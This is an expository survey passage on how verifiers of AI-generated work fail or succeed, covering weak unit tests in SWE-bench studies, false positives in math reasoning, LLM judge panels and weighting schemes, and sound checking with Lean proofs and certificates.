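In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such tests. Their system uses GPT-4o to find where new tests should go in a project and to write them. It then runs these tests on the developers' fix and on an AI-generated patch (a proposed code change). If the results differ, two researchers with testing experience decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

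In one task, a function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test has values missing from both the x and y columns. One agent's patch removes missing values from each column separately and raises an error if the columns then differ in length. It passes the original test but fails when only x has a missing value.

The researchers found inadequate tests on 23 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks and 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On those tasks, 28.4% of the 599 passing Lite patches and 15.7% of the 584 passing Verified patches were wrong. These rates apply only to patches for the tasks with inadequate tests, not to all passing patches on either benchmark.

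Some false acceptances came from the parser that reads the test results rather than from the tests themselves. SWE-bench extracts each test's name and outcome from a text log, and its parser often failed when an entry spanned two lines. A corrected parser exposed 64 wrongly accepted patches on Lite and 79 on Verified.

### One in five passing patches

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in *SWE-ABS*, a later project with the same lead author. They collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents, and ran them against strengthened test suites. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), including at least one on 251 of the tasks.

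One of these tasks, from the web framework Django, repeats the HumanEval error almost exactly. The code has to send a database password to another program as text. The original test uses only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they don't convert other types, such as integers, to text.

The table separates rates on selected tasks from rates on the whole benchmark.

| Tests used | Tasks covered | Passing patches | Rejected as wrong |
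|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 23 Lite tasks found to have weak tests | 599 | 28.4% |
| UTBoost | 26 Verified tasks found to have weak tests | 584 | 15.7% |
| UTBoost, rerun by Yu, Cao and colleagues | all 500 Verified tasks | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS, without 53 disputed tasks' rejections | all 500 Verified tasks | 11,041 | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS | all 500 Verified tasks | 11,041 | 19.8% |

In the 53 disputed tasks, the researchers found by hand that a new test required details specific to the developers' own fix. They revised those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving out all rejections on those tasks gives a more cautious estimate of 15.2%. The researchers sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They were explaining why their own tests had rejected the patches, so this is weaker evidence than a blind review by the projects'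 maintainers would be.

The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. If the strengthened tests are right and every patch that failed the original tests was wrong, 37.8% of the agent's patches were wrong. The original tests passed 16.6% of all its patches despite their being wrong, or 44% of the wrong ones, so f is roughly 0.44 for this strong system. With a true positive rate of 100%, t/f is only 2.3. If all tasks were equally hard, filtering the agent's patches with the original tests would raise its accuracy from 62% to at most 79%, however many patches it wrote.

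Brown and colleagues measured 56% coverage on SWE-bench Lite with the projects' own tests. This figure therefore probably includes tasks for which every accepted patch was wrong. Stroebl and colleagues point out that using the same tests for selection and scoring hides such errors.

Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark in several programming languages, the strengthened tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. However, the sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed. The other tasks had no accepted patches to reject, so the average drop on the full benchmark would be smaller.

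### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests written for one solution can also reject a different solution that works. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark (September 2026). OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

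This is compatible with the SWE-ABS results. The same suite can require the exact wording of an error message and have no test for empty input, so that it rejects some correct patches and accepts some wrong ones. On balance, leaderboard scores could be too high or too low. But if some of the top agent's failed patches were correct, the original tests are a worse verifier than the calculation above suggests. The true positive rate would be below 100%, and the false positive rate would be higher, because the 16.6% of patches that wrongly passed would come from a smaller total of wrong patches.

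FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a code change by a broader standard, whether the project's maintainer would merge it. A maintainer may turn down working code because it is hard to read or does not fit the project, so the same unit tests will usually have lower precision by this standard than by a standard of behavior alone. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, scored 49.1% on the benchmark, the best result in the company's own comparison.

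### More tests and adversarial tests

SWE-ABS shows what different kinds of added tests contribute. In its first stage, GPT-5 writes tests from the issue description, the developers' fix and the existing tests. The system then traces which lines of code affect the fix or depend on it, finds those that no test runs, and prompts for tests that run them. In the second stage, GPT-5 writes deliberately wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests to reject them.

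| Tests added | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Plus tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Plus tests against deliberately wrong patches | 251 | 14.6 points |

Making sure that tests ran every relevant line helped little, because a test can run a faulty line without checking the result that the fault changes. Designing tests around a plausible mistake was more productive. The Django tests already ran the line that handled the password, but never with a value that would reveal the missing conversion.

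SWE-ABS cost about $5 for each task on which it exposed a wrong patch, while its researchers estimate that UTBoost cost $80. The difference is mostly because SWE-ABS found many more such tasks. Averaged over all 500 tasks, SWE-ABS cost about $2.50 per task and UTBoost about $1.60.

Both systems need a known correct fix to check their new tests against. Benchmark designers have one, so they can use the systems to measure how often an agent's passing patches are wrong. The systems cannot directly filter an agent's patches for a new issue, because the programmer does not yet have a correct fix.

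### Tests written by a model

When there is no known solution, a model can write the tests from the task description, but it has to predict the correct result for each input and may get it wrong. Stroebl and colleagues used only tests written by people, and left open how model-written tests would change their results. They expected such tests to reject some correct programs, and thought the gap between weak and strong models could widen if they used tests of different quality.

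Errors in tests accumulate when a program has to pass all of them. Suppose each model-written test has a 3% chance of expecting the wrong result, independently of the others. A suite of 10 tests then has a 26% chance of containing at least one bad test, and a suite of 40 has a 70% chance. Every correct program fails a suite that contains a bad test, so further sampling cannot help on that task. Ranking programs by how many tests they pass avoids this, but it replaces a pass/fail verdict with a score, so selection depends on how reliable the highest scores are.

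A model may also misread the task the same way when writing the program and the tests. The tests then accept the wrong program and reject correct ones, which lowers t and raises f. SWE-ABS produced overly strict tests on 53 of 500 tasks, even though it had access to the developers' fix and included a step meant to remove excessive detail.

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write only test inputs, not expected results. They ran programs already known to be correct on each input and kept the input only if all the programs gave the same result, which became the expected result. This should prevent most false rejections, but it again requires a trusted way to identify correct programs.

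Another method needs test inputs but no expected outputs. It runs the candidate programs on the same inputs, groups those that behave alike, and returns a program from the largest group. This makes majority voting possible for code, although the most common behavior may still be wrong.

### Varying the strength of the verifier

Yoshiyama and colleagues used such tests in a November 2026 experiment that varied the verifier's strength while keeping the problems and the base model fixed. They started with 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming tasks, and kept the 28 that Qwen3-8B solved in at least one of 512 attempts but in fewer than 70% of them. They compared seven verifiers. One accepted every program, and three artificial ones rejected about 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's wrong programs. The other three were the benchmark's public tests, its private tests,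 and the two combined. The combined tests also determined which programs counted as correct.

The number of tests was a poor predictor of how many wrong programs a verifier rejected. The artificial verifier that rejected 25% of wrong programs used an average of 1.3 tests per problem, and the one that rejected 75% used only 1.5. One well-chosen input can expose many different errors, and additional tests that catch the same errors add nothing. The researchers chose these tests based on which wrong programs each one caught, which a developer could not do in advance.

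Drawing more programs improved rejection sampling mainly when the verifier was strong, as the success formula predicts. The table gives expected accuracy for two single-sample accuracies found among the 28 problems, assuming the verifier accepts every correct program.

| Wrong programs rejected | p = 25%, 8 programs | p = 25%, 512 programs | p = 1%, 8 programs | p = 1%, 512 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
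| None | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| 25% | 31% | 31% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 75% | 57% | 57% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| All | 90% | 100% | 7.7% | 99% |

Even when the verifier rejects 75% of wrong programs, sampling 512 programs instead of 8 barely improves accuracy. On the harder problem, raising the rejection rate from 75% to 100% increases accuracy with 512 programs from 4% to 99%.

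Voting by behavior improved with more programs only on problems where the correct behavior was common. The correct behavior was the model's most common one on 10 of the 28 problems, so without a verifier, a vote over very many programs would select a correct answer for only about 36% of the problems.

If the verifier cannot improve, a system can try to raise single-sample accuracy instead. Yoshiyama and colleagues' method does this without using the target problem's tests. One copy of the model invents simpler practice problems related to the target, each with a reference program, and a second copy trains on them before attempting the target. With the verifier that accepts everything, the method raised accuracy by 35 percentage points. Its average score was also higher than that of every other method they tested at all seven verifier strengths.

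The comparison favors the new method in two ways. The method used much more computation than rejection sampling, with about 19,000 practice solutions per target problem over a full training run. It also kept its score from an earlier point in training when a verifier rejected all eight of its final programs, while rejection sampling scored zero in that case. This second advantage matters most with strong verifiers. It does not affect the 35-point gain, which was measured with a verifier that accepts everything and so never rejects all eight programs.

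Training also depended on the model already having some success with the problem. On the nine problems that Qwen3-8B solved in 10% of attempts or fewer, training made almost no difference. With the strongest verifiers, training did slightly worse on these problems than sampling from the untrained model, which could still occasionally produce a correct program that could be identified using the tests.

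## Mathematics in natural language: answer checks, proof graders and panels of judges

A computer cannot run a mathematical argument in English the way it runs a program. The usual automatic check extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer, ignoring the reasoning. When there is no reference answer or the task is to write a proof, a language model often does the checking.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

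One MATH problem asks for a term in the continued fraction of the cube root of 2. The term is the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, a sum of about 3.85. Qwen2.5-Math-7B miscalculated the sum as 3.32 but still answered 3, which is correct because both numbers have the same whole-number part. An answer check therefore accepts the solution despite the error.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read such solutions step by step. The readers counted a solution as a false positive if its answer was right but it omitted an essential step or contained a logical error, a miscalculation, or a misunderstanding of a concept or the problem. But they could overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer. These two instructions conflict in cases like the cube root, so the counts depend partly on the readers'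 judgment.

The candidates came from general Llama models and from Qwen models specialized in mathematics. There were 90 problems from AIME, 100 from MATH and 100 from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. With best-of-N, weighted voting and two kinds of tree search, accuracy generally rose with the number of candidates, N, whether solutions were graded by answer check or by hand. Accuracy graded by hand stayed lower, however, and drawing more candidates did not eliminate unsound solutions.

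On AIME, with 256 candidates per problem, the general models had a much higher false-positive share than the mathematical ones. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower share than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often. One Llama response listed seven steps, carried out none of them, and gave a final answer that matched the reference. For the largest Qwen model, the share rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. This fits with earlier findings: Brown and colleagues found mostly sound reasoning on easy GSM8K problems, and Rao and colleagues found more faulty solutions on problems that had needed more attempts.

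Unsound solutions inflate coverage more than they inflate best-of-N accuracy, because coverage counts a problem as solved if any candidate has the right answer, however the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap between coverage and best-of-N accuracy when people checked the reasoning than when a program checked the answers. Verifier errors therefore do not explain all of the apparent gap, since some problems counted as covered have no sound solution to select.

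Language models are unreliable at spotting these false positives. GPT-4o and two large open models all did poorly at finding them in a set of 453 solutions. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) collected a few flawed solutions with right answers, apparently nine. GPT-4o rejected them 22% of the time and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, 80% of the time. The set is tiny, but o1-preview also rejected far more of the solutions with wrong answers, 69% against GPT-4o's 31%.

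### How often graders accept flawed proofs

A proof has no final answer to check, so the grader must judge the argument itself. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the grader filters proofs for human experts, who read every one it accepts. Discarding a rare valid proof could lose a discovery, so the researchers cap the share of valid proofs the grader may reject, usually at 5% (t ≥ 0.95), and then try to reject as many flawed ones as possible (minimizing f).

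They tested graders on three sets of proofs with known verdicts:

- Putnam100, with 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition
- Hard2Verify, with 200 model-written solutions to hard competition problems
- FirstProof-Eval, with 94 solutions to 20 research-level problems

The table shows the share of flawed proofs that each grader accepted under the 5% cap. OSVerify is their own method.

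| Grader | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, one judgment | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with extra training | 10% | 17% | 38% |
| gpt-5-mini, one judgment | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| gpt-5-mini, 16 votes | 42% | 17% | 57% |
| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 17% | 14% | 40% |

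An entry of 100% means that the single judgment rejected more than 5% of the valid proofs, so staying within the cap required accepting every proof. With multiple votes, the developer can choose how many rejections it takes to discard a proof. Nie and colleagues used models weaker than the current best to imitate problems beyond the grader's ability, so the figures do not describe the strongest graders.

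The number of proofs an expert reads for each valid one found is one divided by precision, or

1 + (1 − p)f/(pt)

Suppose one candidate proof in a hundred is valid and t is 0.95. Without a filter, the expert reads 100 proofs for each valid one. With gpt-oss-120b's error rates on FirstProof-Eval, voting reduces this to 68, OSVerify to 45 and the trained version to 40. Even with the trained version, 39 of every 40 proofs the expert reads are flawed.

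### Proposing errors, then checking them

OSVerify rests on the idea that checking a suspected error is easier than finding one. It works in three steps:

1. Split the proof in two, then split each half again, unless a part is already short enough. For the whole proof and for every part, ask a model to list possible errors, with the full proof in view each time.
2. Show a second model, the validator, one suspected error at a time. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. Repeat this 16 times per suspected error.
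3. Score the proof by its worst suspected error, meaning the one with the most "serious" verdicts, and reject the proof if that number reaches a threshold.

On Hard2Verify, the first step produced about 3.4 suspected errors per proof. A valid proof passes only if the validator dismisses every suspected error, so a longer list catches more flawed proofs but also makes valid ones more likely to be rejected. On FirstProof-Eval, gpt-oss-120b separated serious errors from other suspicions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, compared with 0.68 for separating flawed proofs from valid ones in a single reading.

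Most of OSVerify's advantage over voting seems to come from better questions. Increasing the number of votes on the whole proof from 16 to 64 changed the share of flawed proofs rejected from 41% to 40% on Putnam100 and left it at 36% on FirstProof-Eval. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam100 proof, voting rejected 41% of flawed proofs and OSVerify rejected 86%.

Splitting up the work can also raise error rates, as Zhao and colleagues found when they had a model check pieces of a solution in separate conversations. OSVerify shows the model the whole proof but directs its attention to one part, which may be why it avoids this problem.

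The extra training taught the validator to tell serious errors from harmless ones. A model with access to reference answers had labeled the suspected errors in the training examples. The training helped most on Putnam100, where the valid proofs are official solutions and the flawed ones came from language models, so a validator could gain by learning to recognize official solutions. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote every proof, training brought no improvement. Nie and colleagues instead explain this by saying that the untrained validator already caught nearly every flawed proof for which the first step had listed a real error.

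They also used the test proofs to choose the thresholds in the main comparison. In a separate test on Putnam100, they set the threshold with 100 other valid proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 flawed proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none. With so few valid proofs, one or two can determine the threshold.

With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions held after corrections. In another paper, which proved the 50-year-old Manin constant conjecture, OSVerify caught an error that the human authors and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. The method can therefore find errors that matter to mathematicians, but these cases do not measure how often it accepts a flawed research proof.

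### When more judges lower the ceiling

A developer can also collect more verdicts instead of searching harder for errors. Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability, q, that one call to a randomly chosen judge accepts it. A majority vote over many calls almost certainly accepts the candidate if q is above one half and almost certainly rejects it if q is below. Voting therefore removes the randomness of individual verdicts but not the mistakes that most judges share.

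Let T_k and F_k be the true and false positive rates of a majority vote over k calls, for odd k. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are

(T_k/F_k) × p/(1 − p)

so k calls lower the precision ceiling, compared with one call, exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

Voting hurts when it raises the false acceptance rate by a larger factor than the true acceptance rate. In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are each accepted by three quarters of judges, and the other 40% by one judge in twenty. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a vote over very many calls accepts 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, voting cannot raise that figure. When 40% of sampled answers are correct (p = 0.4), voting therefore lowers the ceiling on accuracy from 56% to 50%.

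The ceiling can rise even when false acceptances increase. Suppose instead that 60% of judges accept each correct answer. The vote then accepts all correct answers rather than 60% of them. This is a larger proportional increase than the one for wrong answers, so the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested the condition with eight language-model judges and answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, choosing a judge at random for each call.

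| Going from one call to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Average ceiling per question | 71.7% before, 71.8% after | 56.9% before, 63.8% after |
| Change in success rate with 4 to 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the questions. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had made independent mistakes at the same average rate, only about 15% would have been. On GPQA, many wrong answers were accepted by only a minority of judges, so voting removed them, and the ceiling rose on 86% of the questions.

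Error rates averaged over all questions can mislead a developer who wants to predict whether more calls will help. On GPQA, the forecast from these averages was a gain of 10.0 points with 64 candidates, about twice the actual 4.8. The averages did not reflect how the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question. When Iyengar kept each calibration question's answers and verdicts together, the forecast was 4.6 points.

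Requiring every judge to agree would stop more of the wrong answers that six out of eight judges accept, but it also discards correct ones. Nie and colleagues tried rejecting a proof if any of 16 judgments found it invalid. On Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, with both models, this rule rejected more than 10% of the valid proofs.

### Weighting weak verifiers

Judges also differ in quality, and a majority vote gives the worst one as much influence as the best. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* presents Weaver, which combines 33 open reward models and judges, giving more weight to the accurate ones. It is hard to tell which ones are accurate without many labeled answers.

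Weaver first turns every score into a yes or a no and drops the least useful verifiers. It then infers accuracy from agreement. Suppose that, among correct candidates and among wrong ones separately, one verifier's verdict does not depend on another's. Write J for a verifier's t − f. For any two verifiers, 1 and 2,

P(both accept) − P(1 accepts) × P(2 accepts) = p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

The left side requires no labels, and labeling about 1% of the questions is enough to estimate p. Suppose half the candidates are correct and the left side is 0.06 for verifiers 1 and 2, 0.03 for 1 and 3, and 0.02 for 2 and 3. Then J₁² is 0.06 × 0.03/(0.02 × 0.25), or 0.36, and J₁ is 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.4 for verifier 2 and 0.2 for verifier 3. Each verifier's J and overall acceptance rate then determine its t and f. Weaver fits the equations for all pairs at once, so no single pair has too much influence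 on the result.

Weaver uses the odds rule for a single verifier to turn the estimates into weights. An acceptance multiplies a candidate's odds of being correct by t/f, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). Weaver then returns the candidate with the highest resulting probability.

Shared mistakes distort this method by making the verifiers that share them seem more accurate. If verifiers 1 and 2 also tend to accept the same wrong answers, the left side of their equation might be 0.08 instead of 0.06. The estimates of J then rise to 0.69 and 0.46 for those two and fall to 0.17 for verifier 3, whose mistakes are independent of theirs. Multiplying the odds adds to the error because it counts the same mistake as two separate pieces of evidence.

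The measured gains are nevertheless large. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct generated 100 candidates per question. The last column shows the share of the gap between majority voting and coverage that Weaver closed.

| Benchmark | One candidate | Majority vote | Weaver | Coverage | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 74% |
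| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 91% |
| MMLU-Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% | 90% |
| Average | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 79% |

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers among 100 candidates will be lucky guesses, and Weaver gets credit for returning one. The paper also describes grouping questions by the share of candidates that were correct and fitting separate weights to each group. This grouping requires labels that a user would not have, so any gain from it would not carry over to ordinary use.

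Some of Weaver's gain comes from new information, since a different model may detect an error that the others missed. The rest comes from giving less weight to poor verifiers. A plain average of ten highly ranked reward models scored only 69.1%, less than majority voting. Adding verifiers one at a time, starting with the best, raised accuracy by up to 8.5% over the best one alone, but each addition helped less than the last. The researchers attribute the diminishing gains to shared biases on hard questions.

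A high Weaver score is more reliable on some benchmarks than on others. In Iyengar's comparison of selection rules, choosing by the combined Weaver score worked well on MATH-500 but reached only about 43% on GPQA, less than choosing by a single judge's verdict. The 43% does not contradict the 72.1% in the table, because Iyengar's test used an older Llama generator and 646 GPQA questions, while the table's figure is for a smaller selection. But the single judge was tested on the same candidates as the combined score, and nine judge calls did better still, so the judges' verdicts contained useful information that the highest combined scores did not reflect.

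### Checking each solution fifty times

Zhao and colleagues used only one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote 200 solutions to each problem and then checked each solution up to 50 times. In each check it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and gave a verdict. A solution's score was the share of favorable verdicts. If the three top-scoring solutions were within five percentage points of one another and disagreed on the answer, the model compared each pair 100 times, looking for where the solutions diverged.

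The table gives the number of problems solved in a single run. LiveBench is a set of recent mathematics and logic questions.

| Method | AIME 2024 (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Repeated checks | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Repeated checks and comparisons | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
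| Coverage | 11 | 495 | 164 | 137 |

Repeating a check 50 times averages out the randomness in one judge's verdicts, but it only estimates how often that judge would approve the solution. On MATH this was not enough to beat majority voting, because the three best solutions to a problem had an average score of nearly 90% and the scores could no longer separate them. Comparing solutions added new information, since a model that overlooks an error in one solution may find it once another solution shows where to look. With comparisons, the method solved ten more MATH problems and beat majority voting.

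Rewriting also made solutions easier for the judge to check. On 120 solutions to AIME problems, the judge wrongly rejected 7% of correct solutions and accepted 7% of wrong ones, at a threshold that roughly balanced the two kinds of error. Without rewriting, the rates were 11% and 12%.

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601, so voting would have chosen the wrong answer. The correct solution scored 98%, while the best-scoring wrong answer, 6, scored 76%.

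On questions with at least one correct candidate, verification became more accurate as the number of candidate solutions grew, even though a larger pool also contains more wrong solutions that the verifier might score highly. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution with clear, rigorous reasoning, which the verifier scores higher than other correct ones. In this range, then, the best scores among correct solutions rose faster than the best scores among wrong ones. The experiments stopped at 200 solutions, so the trend could still reverse at larger numbers.

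At the prices Zhao and colleagues used, checking each of 200 solutions 50 times cost about $650 per AIME problem. Discarding weak solutions after an initial round of ten checks would reduce this to about $200, and using a smaller model as the verifier would reduce it to $12.

### Combining votes and scores

A cheaper approach combines two signals that a system already has, the frequency of each answer and the scores from a small verifier. Montgomery and colleagues tested two such hybrids. One is the score-weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer. The other, pessimistic verification, takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty for rarity. For an answer that appears n times among N solutions, the result is

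average score − α × ln N/(n + 1)

They set α to 0.5. With 32 solutions, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.16 for one that appears ten times. An answer with ten solutions averaging 0.6 therefore beats an answer with one solution scoring 0.95. The penalty protects against rare wrong answers with high scores.

| Selection from 32 candidates | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
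| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Score-weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 65.6% |

The hybrids beat majority voting partly because the verifier's scores add information from the text of each solution. They beat best-of-N partly because an answer's total or average score depends less on a single overrated solution. Scoring 32 solutions added only 2% to the cost of generating them, while a verifier that wrote out its reasoning added over 150%. For small budgets, Montgomery and colleagues therefore got better results by spending the money on more candidates instead.

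Methods that penalize rare answers also penalize rare correct ones. Applied to the scores in Zhao and colleagues' AIME example, with one score per answer, the weighted vote returns 1 and pessimistic verification returns 6, while best-of-N returns the correct answer, 601.

Whether a hybrid helps therefore depends on how common correct answers are. Montgomery and colleagues' generator solved more than half of the problems on a single try. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on five mathematics benchmarks. On all five, weighting the vote by a reward model's scores did worse than using the scores alone. With a smaller verifier, weighted voting did worse on the two hardest benchmarks.

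### Reading all candidates together

Kim and colleagues' own method, the Multi-Sequence Verifier, is a small network that takes as input the generator's internal representations of all the final answers at once and learns from labeled examples to predict which are correct. The method does not fix in advance how much agreement counts. The network can take into account how often an answer recurs, how similar the representations are, and how one candidate differs from the rest.

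To isolate the effect of seeing other candidates, Kim and colleagues trained the same network on one candidate at a time. That version predicted correctness no better than a simpler network that also saw only one candidate, so the full version's improvement came from information in the other candidates. With 64 candidates, the full version was right on 58.7% of problems from AMC 12, a high-school competition, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative, a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The gains were clear only with 16 or more candidates.

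The network normally uses a program that recognizes when two answers are equal, such as 1/2 and 0.5. When Kim and colleagues replaced this program with coin flips and retrained the network, its accuracy on Omni-MATH fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%, while the accuracy of a score-weighted vote fell from 32.1% to 24.6%. The network had evidently learned to do more than count matching answers. It may still fail when the generator makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, because agreement among the candidates then favors the wrong answer.

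### Running code to check a calculation

Other candidates can show a verifier where to look, but they come from the same generator and may share its errors. A computer calculation provides evidence from outside the generator. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) found in *T1* that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model became much worse at checking sums as the number of terms grew, and that letting it write and run code removed most of the decline.

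Their method has a small model turn the reasoning in each candidate into code, runs the code, and discards candidates whose results do not match. A reward model then chooses among the rest. On MATH, this let a 1-billion-parameter Llama outperform an 8-billion-parameter one. Besides running code, the method drew new information from a larger model, whose judgments Kang and colleagues used to train the small verifiers.

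The code tests only the calculations a solution attempts. It would have exposed the wrong cube-root sum, but it could not have checked the Llama response that listed seven steps and carried out none. If a solution starts from the wrong equation, code that follows the same reasoning will confirm the wrong result.

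## Proof checkers, certificates and game rules: verifiers that accept nothing false

A proof checker checks every step of an argument written in a formal language. If it works as designed, it is a sound verifier, meaning that it accepts nothing that is wrong by its formal standard.

### Only the cost of searching remains

When f is zero, the precision ceiling disappears. The chance of success after N candidates is 1 − (1 − tp)^N, so about 3/(tp) candidates give a 95% chance. In the earlier example, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a generator that was right once in a thousand tries could not exceed 1.8% success. With the same t and f = 0, it reaches 95% after about 3,300 candidates and 99.99% after 10,000.

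With a verifier that accepts nothing false, a weak model can match any strong one given enough draws, provided its p is above zero. The better choice is the model with the lower computation per draw divided by tp. Brown and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct always solved more of the formal problems in MiniF2F-MATH than the 70-billion-parameter version did.

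A failed search looks the same whether p is zero or tiny. After 10,000 failures with t = 1, a developer can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3 in 10,000.

Stroebl and colleagues count a check that runs out of time as a false rejection. A check can also run out of memory. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, describes its author's attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The attempt quickly ran out of memory, but the same files compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

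### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When this function is applied to a proof, Lean checks that the proof has the type the function expects, much as a compiler rejects a program that passes text to a function expecting a number. A long proof is a very large expression built from such steps and a few other rules.

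People and AI systems usually write short commands, which other parts of Lean expand into these expressions. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished expression. If a command is faulty or a language model writes nonsense, the expression breaks a rule and the kernel rejects it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, stresses that the parts that build proofs are untrusted by design (de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

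The kernel's verdict therefore doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. Language-model judges accept more wrong answers from stronger generators, but a sound kernel has f = 0 for every generator.

Lean proofs can also cite Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. One recent checker verifies all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

### Certificates that are quick to check

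Some answers need no proof assistant because anyone can check them with a short calculation. An RSA number is the product of two large primes, so multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right. On a small scale, 83 and 97 are correct factors of 8,051 because 83 × 97 = 8,051. But a 2,048-bit RSA number typically has factors of about 1,024 bits, and there are more than 2^1,000 primes of that size. Random guessing has almost no chance of finding the factors, even though each check is quick, so progress has to come from better factoring algorithms, which raise p.

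An explicit counterexample is also a certificate. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, is false in three or more dimensions. That month, the mathematician Terence Tao noted in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

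Some counterexamples are hard to check. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. A number that returned to itself without reaching 1 would disprove the conjecture, and a computer could confirm the loop. A number whose sequence grew without limit would also disprove it, but confirming that would take a proof, because no finite calculation of the sequence could show that the growth never ends.

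### AlphaProof and later provers

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the learning algorithm behind DeepMind's chess and Go programs. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes its training. One network translated about a million problems into Lean, and another searched for a proof or a disproof of each formal statement. Every verified proof then became training data. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful, since a verified proof of the resulting statement is still correct.

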